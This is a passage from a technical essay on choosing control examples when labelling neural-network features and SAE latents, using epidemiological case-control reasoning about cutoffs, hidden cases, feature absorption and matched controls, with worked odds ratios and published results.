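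Controls should also match the activating snippets in length and position. If activating snippets come from anywhere in a document and controls are always the first 32 tokens, the controls will be full of titles, greetings and datelines, and the label may describe the feature partly by their absence. A researcher who removes duplicates, foreign-language text or broken formatting from the controls has to remove them from the activating examples too.

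Format also matters for comparable accuracy, Wacholder and colleagues' requirement that errors in measuring the exposure be similar for cases and controls. Pipelines often mark the tokens on which a feature fired, but a control has no such tokens, so an explainer may read the marked passages closely and skim the rest. One remedy is to mark a token at a similar position in each control and tell the explainer that the feature did not fire there.

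Random controls sampled this way from the same corpus remove control-source bias. They are enough when a rough label will do, such as "legal text" or "Python code", or when the true concept has no regular companions in the corpus. They can also work when the concept has companions, if there are enough controls and something other than the explainer counts the concepts in them. In the carton example, cats appeared in 3% of the random images, so a researcher who wants 30 control images with cats needs about 1,000 images. An image classifier can count cats and cartons in that many images within minutes, but an explainer given nine control images at a time, as in the experiments of Bouanani and colleagues, will usually get none with a cat.

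## The activation level that makes an example a control

A researcher who draws controls from the right corpus still has to decide how weakly an input must activate the feature to count as a control. Researchers studying lung cancer rarely have this problem, because most people clearly have the disease or clearly don't. But activation varies by degree, like blood pressure, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff. If a study defines high blood pressure as 140 or above, a man with a reading of 139 counts as a healthy control, even though his reading is almost the same as that of a patient at 140.

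### The rules in use

Bouanani and colleagues accept an image as a control if its activation is below the feature's mean over the dataset. Which images qualify depends on the feature. Suppose an SAE latent is zero on 99% of images and averages 5 on the rest. Its mean is 0.05, and nearly all the images below that have an activation of exactly zero. But if a neuron responds a little to most images and very strongly to a few, those few raise its mean, so well over half the dataset can qualify, including images that activate the neuron moderately.

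Paulo and colleagues count a latent as firing on an input whenever its activation is above zero, as does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data. Paulo and colleagues justify this rule by the sparsity of SAE latents, since most of the variation in a latent's activation lies in whether it fires at all. However, some SAEs keep only the K largest activations on each input, so a latent that just misses the cut gets the same zero as one with no response. The rule is also useless for the neurons of most current language models, which almost never output exactly zero.

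Other methods use the inputs with the lowest activations. *CoSy* (2024) describes FALCON as an image-labelling method that collects the least activating images and removes their concepts from the label. Bouanani and colleagues object that this deletes a concept entirely even when it is partly relevant. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier team's test in which participants saw the nine images that activate a neuron most and the nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images also activates it strongly.

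| Rule | What it admits for an SAE latent | What it admits for a neuron that can go negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below the mean | All silent inputs and the very weakest activations | Often half the dataset or more, from moderate to strongly negative |
| Exactly zero | All silent inputs | Almost nothing |
| Lowest quantile | An arbitrary selection of silent inputs, since they all tie at zero | The negative end, perhaps with some inputs near zero |
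| Most negative value | Does not apply | Only the extreme negative end |

### A token or a whole passage

A language model feature has a separate activation on every token, so a control can be a single token where the feature is inactive or a passage where it is inactive on every token. Paulo and colleagues use both kinds to score feature labels. In their detection test, a language model reads a label and decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In their fuzzing test, the model sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. EleutherAI created the incorrectly marked examples by marking inactive tokens in passages that do activate the feature.

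Silent tokens from an activating passage share its topic, author and style. Comparing them with the activating tokens can show that a feature fires on "return" and not on "stock", but it can't show that the feature fires only in financial news, because both words come from there. Comparing activating passages with silent ones can show that, though it gives less evidence about which word matters. Paulo and colleagues note that a label that names the right tokens but ignores context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, especially if the tokens are common. EleutherAI also found that its scoring model failed badly on the wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were on random tokens. An explainer might have similar trouble learning from silent tokens.

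Silent passages, in which the neuron never fires, become rarer as passages get longer. If a neuron fires on one token in 20, independently of the others, about 19% of 32-token passages are silent, but only about two in a million 256-token passages are. Real activations cluster, so the true shares are higher, but long silent passages will still be unusual texts, and the explainer may describe what makes them unusual. For a latent that fires on one token in 10,000, about 97% of 256-token passages are silent, so silent passages are not unusual.

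For images, the equivalent choice is how to combine activations across positions. Bouanani and colleagues average them over the whole image for convolutional neurons. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 wherever there is a carton and at 0 elsewhere, and a carton covers 2 of the 49 positions in a picture. The average is 0.41, compared with 10 for a picture filled with cartons, so the picture with the small carton could easily end up among the controls. Taking the highest activation instead, as Ma and colleagues did with their reasoning texts, would exclude it, but a single stray activation would then also exclude a picture with no carton.

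### Neurons with a positive and a negative end

In many older networks a neuron's activation can't fall below zero. Most current language models use gated neurons, which compute

activation = SiLU(g) · u

Here g and u are different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, which opens the gate, and close to zero when g is very negative, which closes it. The activation can be positive or negative because u can have either sign.

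*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellows programme, explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector w to the model's running internal state. With an activation of 3 it adds 3w, and with −3 it adds −3w, which is equally large but in the opposite direction. It adds almost nothing only when its activation is near zero. The inputs with the lowest (most negative) activations are therefore among those on which the neuron changes the internal state the most.

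The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" when a prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel or the password cracker John the Ripper. The neuron's activation is negative in both cases, and only negative activations occur with its gate open. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. A researcher who compared the neuron's highest-activating texts with its lowest would treat the prompts about John as controls and so leave John out of the label.

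Researchers who study neurons now often treat positive and negative activations separately and call each side a pole. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of one model, Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. If that is roughly right, comparing strongly positive examples with strongly negative ones usually contrasts two different concepts, but the labeller wanted to compare a concept with its absence. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That is reassuring about single activations, but it doesn't rule out unrelated concepts at the two poles, because a neuron is never positive and negative at once.

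Suppose a neuron has large positive activations on contracts and large negative ones on recipes, and 95 of its 100 top texts have a formal tone. If the controls are texts with activations near zero, and 50 in 100 of those are formal, the odds ratio for formal tone is (95 × 50) / (5 × 50) = 19. If the controls are recipes, and only 5 in 100 of those are formal, the odds ratio rises to (95 × 95) / (5 × 5) = 361. Using recipes as controls will similarly raise the odds ratio for any other property that recipes lack.

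Inputs with activations near zero make better controls, and there is some evidence on how wide the near-zero band can be. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a large Qwen model have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. That result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models with the same allowed rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased. In models like these, many activations that look weak still matter, so the band should be narrower. A labeller can then describe each extreme separately against the same near-zero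 controls.

### Controls that contain the concept

In a medical study, a supposedly healthy control may have the disease but be undiagnosed. Similarly, in feature labelling, a control input may contain the concept even though the feature does not activate or activates below the threshold. Such inputs make the controls look more like the activating examples than they should.

Suppose a concept appears in 90% of activating examples and 5% of true controls. The odds ratio is (90 × 95) / (10 × 5) = 171. Now suppose a fifth of the controls are hidden cases, which show the concept as often as the activating examples do. The concept then appears in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22% of the controls, and the odds ratio falls to (90 × 78) / (10 × 22) = 32.

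| Hidden cases among the controls | Controls with the concept | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 171 |
| 5% | 9.25% | 88 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 58 |
| 20% | 22% | 32 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 9.9 |

Even 5% of hidden cases cuts the odds ratio nearly in half. An odds ratio of 32 is still large enough for a careful count to reveal the concept, but an explainer may discard a concept that appears in two of nine controls.

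This arithmetic assumes that the hidden cases are typical of the inputs with the concept. If the carton neuron mainly misses cartons in dark photographs, the controls will contain extra dark photographs. These hidden cases weaken the evidence for "carton" and also make "bright lighting" a false candidate concept.

Some hidden cases come from the way latents interact. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested small SAEs on artificial data with known true features. With ten features, some latents that fired on a feature alone seemed to stop firing when a second feature was also present. The effect was mild with 100 features, which the paper describes as more realistic, so this is probably a minor cause. Weak activations and feature absorption are more serious causes.

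### Weak activations

In July 2024 EleutherAI used SAEs trained on the small model GPT-2 to compare labels made from the top ten, twenty or forty activating examples with labels made from a random sample of everything that activated the latent. Labels made from the top examples were narrow and fitted weaker activations poorly. Klindt and colleagues had seen something similar when they automated the test with the new images, as accuracy fell when those images activated the neuron less extremely.

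Paulo and colleagues later measured the trade-off on more than 500 features. They scored each label on 100 silent examples and 100 activating ones, ten from each tenth of the activation range. Labels made from the top examples wrongly matched fewer silent examples but missed more activating ones, particularly in the lower tenths. Labels made from the whole range did better in those tenths and had higher average accuracy, though some were too broad to be useful. The mix of strong and weaker examples in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* is a compromise between these two approaches.

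The threshold is hard to choose partly because weak activations often have a looser meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines of the period. The label will be "the Titanic" if a passage about another liner counts as a control, and something like "ships and voyages of that era" if it counts as an activating example. Each label fits its own threshold, so a label is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold was used.

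A simple precaution is to leave a gap between the two groups, for example by taking activating examples from the top tenth of the activation range and controls only from inputs where the feature is inactive. The study-base principle allows researchers to leave out the inputs in between because the exclusion applies to both groups. The label will then describe strong activation, and researchers can test separately how far down the range it holds.

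### Feature absorption

A gap does not remove hidden cases on which the latent does not fire at all. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a common reason for these cases in *A is for Absorption*, which studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. One latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires on that token instead.

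The penalty that keeps SAEs sparse can stop a latent from firing on an example that has its feature. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 in the model's activations, where p represents "starts with S" and c represents "short". On the word "short", the model's activation contains p + c. If the SAE uses a separate latent for each direction, each has activation 1 and the total penalty is 2. But the SAE can give the "short" latent the direction (p + c)/√2, and then that latent alone reconstructs p + c exactly with activation √2, or about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent must then have activation 0 on "short", or the reconstruction would contain p twice. It still fires on other S-words. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the training loss when one feature occurs only together with another.

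They also produced feature absorption in a toy model with four true features and four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made feature 1, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with feature 0, present in 25%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, so it failed to fire on a fifth of the inputs with feature 0. If controls were drawn at random from the inputs on which this latent did not fire, about 6% of them would contain feature 0. Controls chosen for their similarity to the activating examples could contain it much more often, since inputs with feature 0 resemble those examples most.

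In the Gemma example, the researchers checked that the model still used the letter. The "short" latent points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

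Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. Their measure is conservative because it requires that the main latents not activate at all and that one other latent dominate. It misses cases where the main latents activate weakly or several other latents contribute. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a second, fractional measure, which also counts cases where the main latents account for only part of the concept.

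Feature splitting is a related effect that divides a concept more cleanly. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". If capital-L words serve as controls for the lowercase latent, its label becomes "lowercase", without "starts with L". That label is misleading, but someone who sees both latents can easily reconstruct the concept. Absorption leaves less orderly gaps. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once those have their own latents.

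Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse, a case where apples, bananas and pears all share one fruit latent and lose their own. They derive when this is the cheaper solution for an SAE that pays a fixed price λ per active latent. With k kinds of fruit active, separate latents cost kλ. One shared latent costs λ plus an error of α² for each kind, where α measures how far each kind departs from the common direction. The shared latent is cheaper when

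λ > α² · k/(k − 1)

Under this kind of absorption, pears activate the latent along with apples, so they never become hidden cases. The two meanings of "absorption" have opposite consequences for controls.

The toy model also suggests a way to find hidden cases before they reach the explainer. The direction for feature 0 is still present in the model's activation when its latent is silent. A researcher can project the activation on each silent input onto the latent's direction and drop the inputs with high values. This will also discard some true controls, because many directions overlap in a real model, but silent inputs are plentiful.

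### Whether a silent feature is simply silent

One can object that none of these controls is misclassified, because a feature's activation on an input, unlike a diagnosis, can't be wrong. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", a label that leaves out "short" describes the latent accurately, and anyone who plans to use the latent as a detector needs to know that it misses that word. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) makes a related point with an invented latent that fires on seven of ten S-words. The other three, "short", "small" and "sound", activate more specific latents. The paper doesn't count them as pure false negatives, because the SAE as a whole still accounts for them.

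The objection is convincing for neurons, because they are part of the model and their inactivity is part of its computation. It is weaker for SAE latents. The model represents the first letter of "short" much as it does for other S-words, and the latent doesn't fire on "short" because of how the SAE divides information among its latents. The explanation "starts with S, except short" therefore describes the latent correctly but misdescribes what the model represents.

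A contrast is also unlikely to produce such a precise label. If an explainer is given the seven words that activate the latent alongside "short", "small" and "sound", every word in both lists starts with S, so the letter can't distinguish them. The explainer then has to find some other difference, when the lists differ only in which words have their own latents. The resulting label would be wrong about both the latent and the model.

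How to treat the hidden cases therefore depends on what the label is for. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. For discovery, hidden cases should stay out of the controls, because the aim is to learn that first letters matter. A researcher can then train a classifier on labelled words to detect first letters more reliably. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, no SAE latent matched such a classifier. If someone will use a latent to monitor for bias or deception, its gaps matter, and the hidden cases should be listed as exceptions next to a label made without them.

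## Matching controls to activating examples

Choosing a corpus and an activation cutoff usually leaves thousands of inputs that could serve as controls. In the carton neuron example, only three of the controls picked at random had a cat in them. The alternative is to match the controls to the activating examples on some property, called the matching variable.

### What matching does in a case-control study

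Lung cancer patients are mostly old, while a random sample of healthy people is much younger. If a researcher compares smokers with non-smokers of the same age, there will be many patients and few controls among the old, and the reverse among the young. Choosing controls of the same ages as the patients gives every age group enough of both, which makes the comparison more precise. Pearce (2016), in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, gives this as one reason to match. Another reason is to hold fixed something that is hard to measure well, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by using neighbours as controls.

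Matching on age does not remove confounding by age, though many researchers believe it does. Pearce shows this with an invented population in which the exposure doubles the odds of disease among both the young and the old, but old people fall ill more often and have the exposure less often.

| | Young, exposed / not | Old, exposed / not | Odds ratio ignoring age | Odds ratio within age groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
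| 390 cases | 80 / 10 | 100 / 200 | | |
| 390 random controls | 156 / 39 | 39 / 156 | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| 390 age-matched controls | 72 / 18 | 60 / 240 | 1.68 | 2.00 |

With random controls, an analysis that ignores age makes the exposure look slightly protective. With age-matched controls, the same analysis gives an estimate of 1.68, which is closer to the truth but still too low. Because age and exposure are correlated, controls of the same age as the cases also resemble them in exposure, and this hides part of the effect. Only the comparison within age groups gives the true value of 2.00. Matching narrows the 95% confidence interval only slightly here, from 1.38–2.89 to 1.42–2.81. In *A simulation study on matched case-control designs*, matching on a confounder also greatly reduced the bias without removing it, and precision didn't clearly improve.

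*Thrombosis after Travel* discusses a study that compared people who had had blood clots with a control group made up of their partners. Partners are useful controls because they share many habits that are hard to measure. But they also tend to travel together, so simply counting the travellers in each group would have understated the risk from travel. The investigators removed this bias with an analysis that accounted for the matching.

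The methods review *Causal Diagrams* explains that matching can prevent confounding in a cohort study. The researcher matches exposed people to unexposed people of the same age, so age can't explain a difference in disease between the two groups. In a case-control study, the researcher instead matches sick people to healthy people, and the exposed people can still be younger than the unexposed.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

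When each activating example has its own control, the analysis can compare them pair by pair. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a feature that fires on some customer-service emails is responding to apologies. The researcher pairs each of 100 activating emails with a similar email on which the feature doesn't fire.

| | Control has an apology | Control has none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activating email has an apology | 20 pairs | 40 pairs |
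| Activating email has none | 5 pairs | 35 pairs |

The matched-pair odds ratio is the number of pairs in which only the activating email has an apology, divided by the number in which only the control has one. Here it is 40/5 = 8. The ratio leaves out the other 55 pairs because both emails have an apology or neither does, so they provide no evidence about whether apologies make a difference.

Someone who ignored the pairing would count 60 apologies among the activating emails and 25 among the controls, and get an odds ratio of (60 × 75) / (40 × 25) = 4.5. The reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that ignoring individual matching usually pulls the odds ratio towards 1 in this way.

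A little algebra shows why the ratio of disagreeing pairs avoids the problem. In a given pair, let p be the probability that the activating email has an apology and q the probability that its control has one. Both will be higher for emails about late deliveries than for emails about passwords. For pairs of one kind, the expected ratio is

p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q) = [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

The right-hand side is the odds ratio for emails of that kind, whether apologies are common or rare among them. If the odds ratio is the same for every kind, the ratio over all the pairs also estimates it.

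The estimate is based on only 45 pairs and depends mostly on the five in the smaller group, so the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 20. Of nine such pairs given to an explainer, about four would disagree. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, reports that matching reduces precision when nearly everyone in a matched set has the same exposure.

### Why labellers match

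Epidemiologists match controls to cases on a known nuisance variable, such as age, so they can study something else. If every control is as old as its case, the study can't show whether age matters. For a labeller, this limitation is the main reason to match, because matching on cats keeps "cat" out of the carton neuron's label.

An epidemiologist can decide in advance to match on age and sex, but a labeller doesn't know beforehand which property is the concept and which ones merely accompany it. Most labelling methods instead match on overall similarity, as measured by another model. The controls tend to share whatever properties that measure captures with the activating examples. Properties it misses can differ between the two sets by accident and end up in the label.

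### Subtracting labels

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat et al., 2023) introduced FALCON, the method that deletes the controls' concepts from the label. Bouanani and colleagues describe its controls as images that resemble the activating images but activate the feature weakly. FALCON lists the concepts in each set separately. For the carton neuron, the list might be "cat, carton, fur, indoors" for the activating images and "cat, sofa, indoors" for the controls. Deleting the shared concepts leaves "carton, fur".

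Controls are matched by image similarity, but the subtraction depends on which words the lists use. If the activating list contains "kitten" and the control list contains "cat", the subtraction leaves "kitten" in place. The lists also omit how often each concept appears. A concept in 95 activating images and two controls has an odds ratio in the hundreds, yet the subtraction removes it if those two controls are enough to put it on the control list.

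Kalibhat and colleagues checked their labels with people. According to *CoSy*, workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site saw strongly and weakly activating images and chose the best of the explanations produced by several methods. Only about 20% of single neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, and Kalibhat and colleagues turned to groups of neurons that activate together. The search settings for finding these groups depend heavily on the model and dataset, which Bouanani and colleagues give as a reason to return to single neurons.

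### Nearest neighbours

Bouanani and colleagues match with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. CLIP turns an image or a phrase into a vector, written φ, so that an image and a phrase that describes it point in similar directions. For each activating image x⁺, they look for its control x⁻ as follows:

x⁻ = the image x with the largest φ(x⁺)·φ(x), among all images that activate the feature less than its mean

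When the vectors have length 1, the dot product φ(x⁺)·φ(x) is the cosine of the angle between them. The closest match for a photograph of a cat in a carton will usually be another photograph of a cat indoors. The researcher doesn't have to list cats, rooms or lighting, because the vector covers all of them.

CLIP's weaknesses affect the matches. If its vectors barely change with blur, a sharp photograph can get a blurred control. The search also returns the closest image even when it isn't very similar, and Bouanani and colleagues concede that a small or specialised dataset may contain no good match. The rule allows one image to serve as the control for several activating images, so nine controls may include fewer than nine different pictures.

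For text, EleutherAI's open-source library *Delphi* offers a similar search. It embeds the activating and non-activating snippets with a small sentence model and finds the non-activating snippets closest in meaning to the activating ones. Its contrastive explainer then puts both kinds of snippet in one prompt. The stated purpose is to make the explainer less likely to name properties that non-activating text also has. The example settings allow up to 15 activating snippets and five controls, so most activating snippets have no control of their own. The documentation reports no measurements of how much this helps.

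This method matches controls on the meaning of the whole snippet, which suits some features better than others. For the idiom latent, a snippet about someone who is "over the moon" about a promotion might get a control about someone who is delighted with a promotion. That is an excellent control because it shares the topic and mood but lacks the idiom. The method suits a latent that fires on the second item of a list less well, because a snippet on the same topic will often contain a list too, or differ from the activating one in many ways unrelated to lists. A sentence model compresses a snippet into one vector, and a single token that determines the activation may barely change that vector.

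### Neighbouring latents

Researchers can use the SAE itself to find controls that resemble the activating examples, because latents with similar decoder directions often respond to related things. They can rank the other latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions to latent i's, then collect inputs on which one of the closest latents fires and latent i does not. If latent i fires on "stop" after "don't", for example, a neighbour might fire on "stop" in road signs or bus timetables. Those inputs would show that the word alone isn't enough to activate latent i.

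Controls taken from neighbouring latents reflect distinctions in the model's own representations, which an outside embedding model may ignore. But they also depend on how the SAE happened to divide concepts among latents, which is risky when there is absorption. For example, if the "short" latent in Gemma 2 were used as a neighbour of the "starts with S" latent, all the controls it supplied would begin with S. Controls from a single neighbour also share that neighbour's concept, so if the neighbour fires on road signs, the label can end up describing the absence of road signs. Taking a few inputs from each of several neighbours reduces this problem.

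### Edited and generated controls

A researcher who can't find a close match may be able to make one. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), a dataset of paired images and captions built for other purposes, shows how this can work for text. The method replaces a noun in an image caption, generating ten candidate captions for each noun. It keeps a candidate only if the new word is also a noun and a sentence model scores the similarity of the two captions between 0.80 and 0.91. The lower limit excludes unrelated subjects, and the upper limit should exclude near-synonyms. From the remaining captions, the method chooses the one most predictable under the language model GPT-2.

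The edited caption matches the original on every other word. The comparison only tests what was edited, so replacing nouns will never reveal that a feature responds to a verb or to the length of the sentence. But editing allows a stronger design. Someone who replaces "carton" with "basket" and then measures the activation has fixed the exposure before observing the outcome, as in a matched cohort study.

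Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, generate controls without choosing a concept beforehand. They start from an image's internal representation z and a direction v for the feature, and move z until the feature's activation a reaches a target a*:

z* = z + v · (a* − a(z)) / ‖v‖²

For a feature measured as a(z) = v·z, the new activation exactly equals the target, a*. The method is run once with a high target and once with a low one. A diffusion model, which generates images, then produces a picture from each result. If this works, the two pictures show the same face with and without glasses, and the explainer only has to say what changed.

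The two pictures are matched on everything in the representation except movement along v. If the directions for glasses and old age overlap, removing the glasses will also make the face younger. The diffusion model must fill in any detail that the representation omits, and it may do so differently in the two pictures. Its pictures also reproduce the representation imperfectly. When the researchers fed them back into the vision model, the average cosine similarity with the original representation was 0.75 for faces and 0.84 for satellite images.

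| Source of the control | What it shares with the activating example | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label subtraction | Resemblance between images, then shared words | Synonyms survive and frequencies disappear |
| Nearest image in CLIP space | Whatever CLIP registers | Unregistered differences, distant matches |
| Nearest snippet in *Delphi* | Overall meaning | One decisive token hardly affects the match |
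| Inputs of a neighbouring latent | A similar direction in the SAE | The neighbour may have absorbed the concept |
| Edited caption | All words except the replaced one | The editor has to guess what to change |
| Generated image | The representation, apart from one direction | Overlapping concepts change too |

### Contrastive Semantic Projection

Bouanani and colleagues use their matched controls both to propose candidate labels and to choose among them. To propose labels, they give the vision-language model the activating images and their controls as two separate grids, and prompt it for concepts of at most four words that appear in all the activating images and in none of the controls. Taken literally, this criterion is much stricter than an odds ratio, since one half-hidden carton among the controls would rule out "carton".

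The second grid raised the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529 and the average label length from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. The new labels were also slightly closer to the activating images (by 1.0%) and further from the controls (by 0.6%), as measured by CLIP.

For the choice among candidates they introduce Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP). It removes from each activating image's CLIP vector the part that points in the same direction as its control:

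v = φ(x⁺) − γ · (φ(x⁺)·φ(x⁻)) · φ(x⁻)

The number γ sets how much to remove, from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole shared part. A simplified case with two perpendicular directions, one for cartons and one for cats, shows the effect. Suppose an activating image has the vector (0.6, 0.8), because the cat is more prominent than the carton, and its control has (0, 1), a cat and nothing else. Without the control, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6, so the label is "cat". The product of the two vectors is 0.8, and removing the whole shared part gives

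(0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 · (0, 1) = (0.6, 0)

Now "carton" scores 0.6 and "cat" scores 0. CSP repeats this for every pair, adds up the results with more weight on images that activate the feature more strongly, and picks the candidate phrase whose CLIP vector best fits the sum. The method assumes that the control lacks the feature's own concept, and its results can be badly wrong when the control contains it.

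### Results on natural images

The main test covered 200 units in each of four networks: two image classifiers and two SAEs trained on CLIP's activations. Each unit had 30 activating images and 30 controls. The basic vocabulary was the class names from the ImageNet-21k image collection. In further runs, the researchers added labels that a vision-language model proposed with or without controls.

CSP was compared with three other methods. SemanticLens averages the CLIP vectors of the activating images and finds the phrase closest to that average. CLIP-Dissect also relies on the most activating images. Linear Explanations fits a linear model that predicts activations from concepts, using images from the whole activation range.

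Three measures assess the labels:

- **Mean activation:** an image generator draws pictures of the label, and the score is the unit's average response to them as a share of its highest response to any real image.
- **AUC:** the probability that a picture of the label activates the unit more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance.
- **Simulation correlation:** the correlation, over real images, between the unit's activation and how well a separate image-text model thinks the label fits.

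The first two follow *CoSy*, which tested them on output neurons whose correct label is known. For the classifier ResNet-18, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98, and random labels averaged 0.47.

| Method | Mean activation, all vocabularies | AUC, with contrastive labels | Simulation correlation, with contrastive labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 43.3% | 0.90 | 25.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 40.8% | 0.88 | 25.1% |
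| Linear Explanations | 39.1% | 0.88 | 28.3% |
| SemanticLens | 38.0% | 0.85 | 24.8% |

CSP's mean activation is 6% higher than CLIP-Dissect's, 11% higher than Linear Explanations' and 14% higher than SemanticLens's. These are relative gains, and the largest is about five percentage points in absolute terms. CSP had the highest mean activation in every network, with the biggest gains on one classifier and one SAE. Linear Explanations had the highest simulation correlation in every network, probably because it learns from weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones. CSP seems better at finding what activates a unit most strongly, which is what its 30 top images contain.

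Controls helped less with proposing labels than with choosing among them. Adding labels proposed from activating images alone raised mean activation by 8% across all methods, and adding labels proposed with controls raised it by 10%. Most of that improvement came from having a richer vocabulary.

The controls for the spider-web latent were a good match. They contained insects and spiders but no webs, so CSP removed what the animals had in common and chose "spider web". Another unit's top images showed a kind of palm that often grows at holiday resorts. SemanticLens labelled the unit "resort area" and Linear Explanations labelled it "palm", while CSP chose "thatch palm". A third unit's activating images were landscapes with many trees, and its controls were landscapes with grass, mountains or snow. Without contrastive proposals in the vocabulary, CSP chose "cedar of Lebanon", and pictures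 of it activated the unit at 7% of its maximum. Once "natural forest setting" was available, CSP chose it instead, and pictures of that activated the unit at 25%.

These experiments compare matched controls with no controls. They include no random controls, so they can't show how much of the gain came from matching and how much from having any comparison at all.

### Matched, random and generated controls compared

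Meissen and colleagues did include random controls. They labelled SAE features on computer-generated faces, microscope images of head and neck cancer, and satellite images. GPT-4.1 wrote labels for all three, and Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, also wrote labels for the faces. GPT-4.1 then read each label and judged which of up to 200 new images showed the concept. Half of these images activated the feature. The judgments were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall, and guessing would score about 50%.

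| Controls | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Cancer tissue | Satellite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, by all features' activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest neighbour, by representation | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

No strategy was best everywhere, but nearest-neighbour controls did worse than random controls in every column. With GPT-4.1, they also did worse than no controls. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images that differ only in the desired concept are rare. The explainer probably often described some incidental difference between the images. If its labels had only been too narrow, mainly recall would have fallen, but for faces with GPT-4.1, precision fell by about as much.

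I don't think this result shows that matching is a bad idea, because their retrieval rule differs from the one in CSP. They first moved each activating image's representation to a target activation and then looked for the closest real image. The target was high within the range that counts as inactive. For activating images from the top tenth of the active range, it was the 95th percentile of the inactive range. Inactive images with activations that high are the most likely to contain the concept weakly. The search formula also doesn't limit the activation of the image it returns. A fair test would draw matched and random controls from the same band of low activation.

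Generated controls did best on faces with GPT-4.1, though not with Qwen3-VL. Meissen and colleagues attribute the controls' success to the kind of concept involved. Glasses and hats are local additions that an image generator can remove. "Open water" fills a satellite image, so it is unclear what the same image would look like without it. Poor image quality seems a less likely explanation for the satellite results, since the generator reproduced satellite representations more closely than face representations, although cosines from different datasets aren't strictly comparable.

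A smaller test used 14 facial attributes with known names. Labels made with random controls scored 85.2%, labels made with generated controls 87.5%, and the correct names 88.2%. With random controls, the explainer labelled the direction for dark hair "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Random controls that include hats can suggest this label, and generating a control that changes only the hair colour avoids the problem.

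Random and generated controls often succeeded on different features among the 512 SAE features found in faces. Both gave scores above 75% for 116 features, only random controls did for 60, and only generated controls did for 54. Neither did for 281 features, more than half. Choosing the better label for each feature would raise the average score to 72.1%, but some of that gain is luck, since the better of two noisy scores is higher on average than either.

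### Pairs or pooled sets

The matched-pair odds ratio is a reason to show explainers each activating example next to its own control. But epidemiologists don't always analyse matched data in pairs. Pearce recommends doing so when the matching was nearly individual, as with siblings, or used so many factors that hardly any two pairs are alike. For matching on age or sex, grouping the data by that factor is enough and can be more precise. In his example, grouping by age gives an interval of 1.42 to 2.81, compared with 1.40 to 2.89 for pairs. *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* likewise finds pair-by-pair analysis unnecessary when researchers match only on age.

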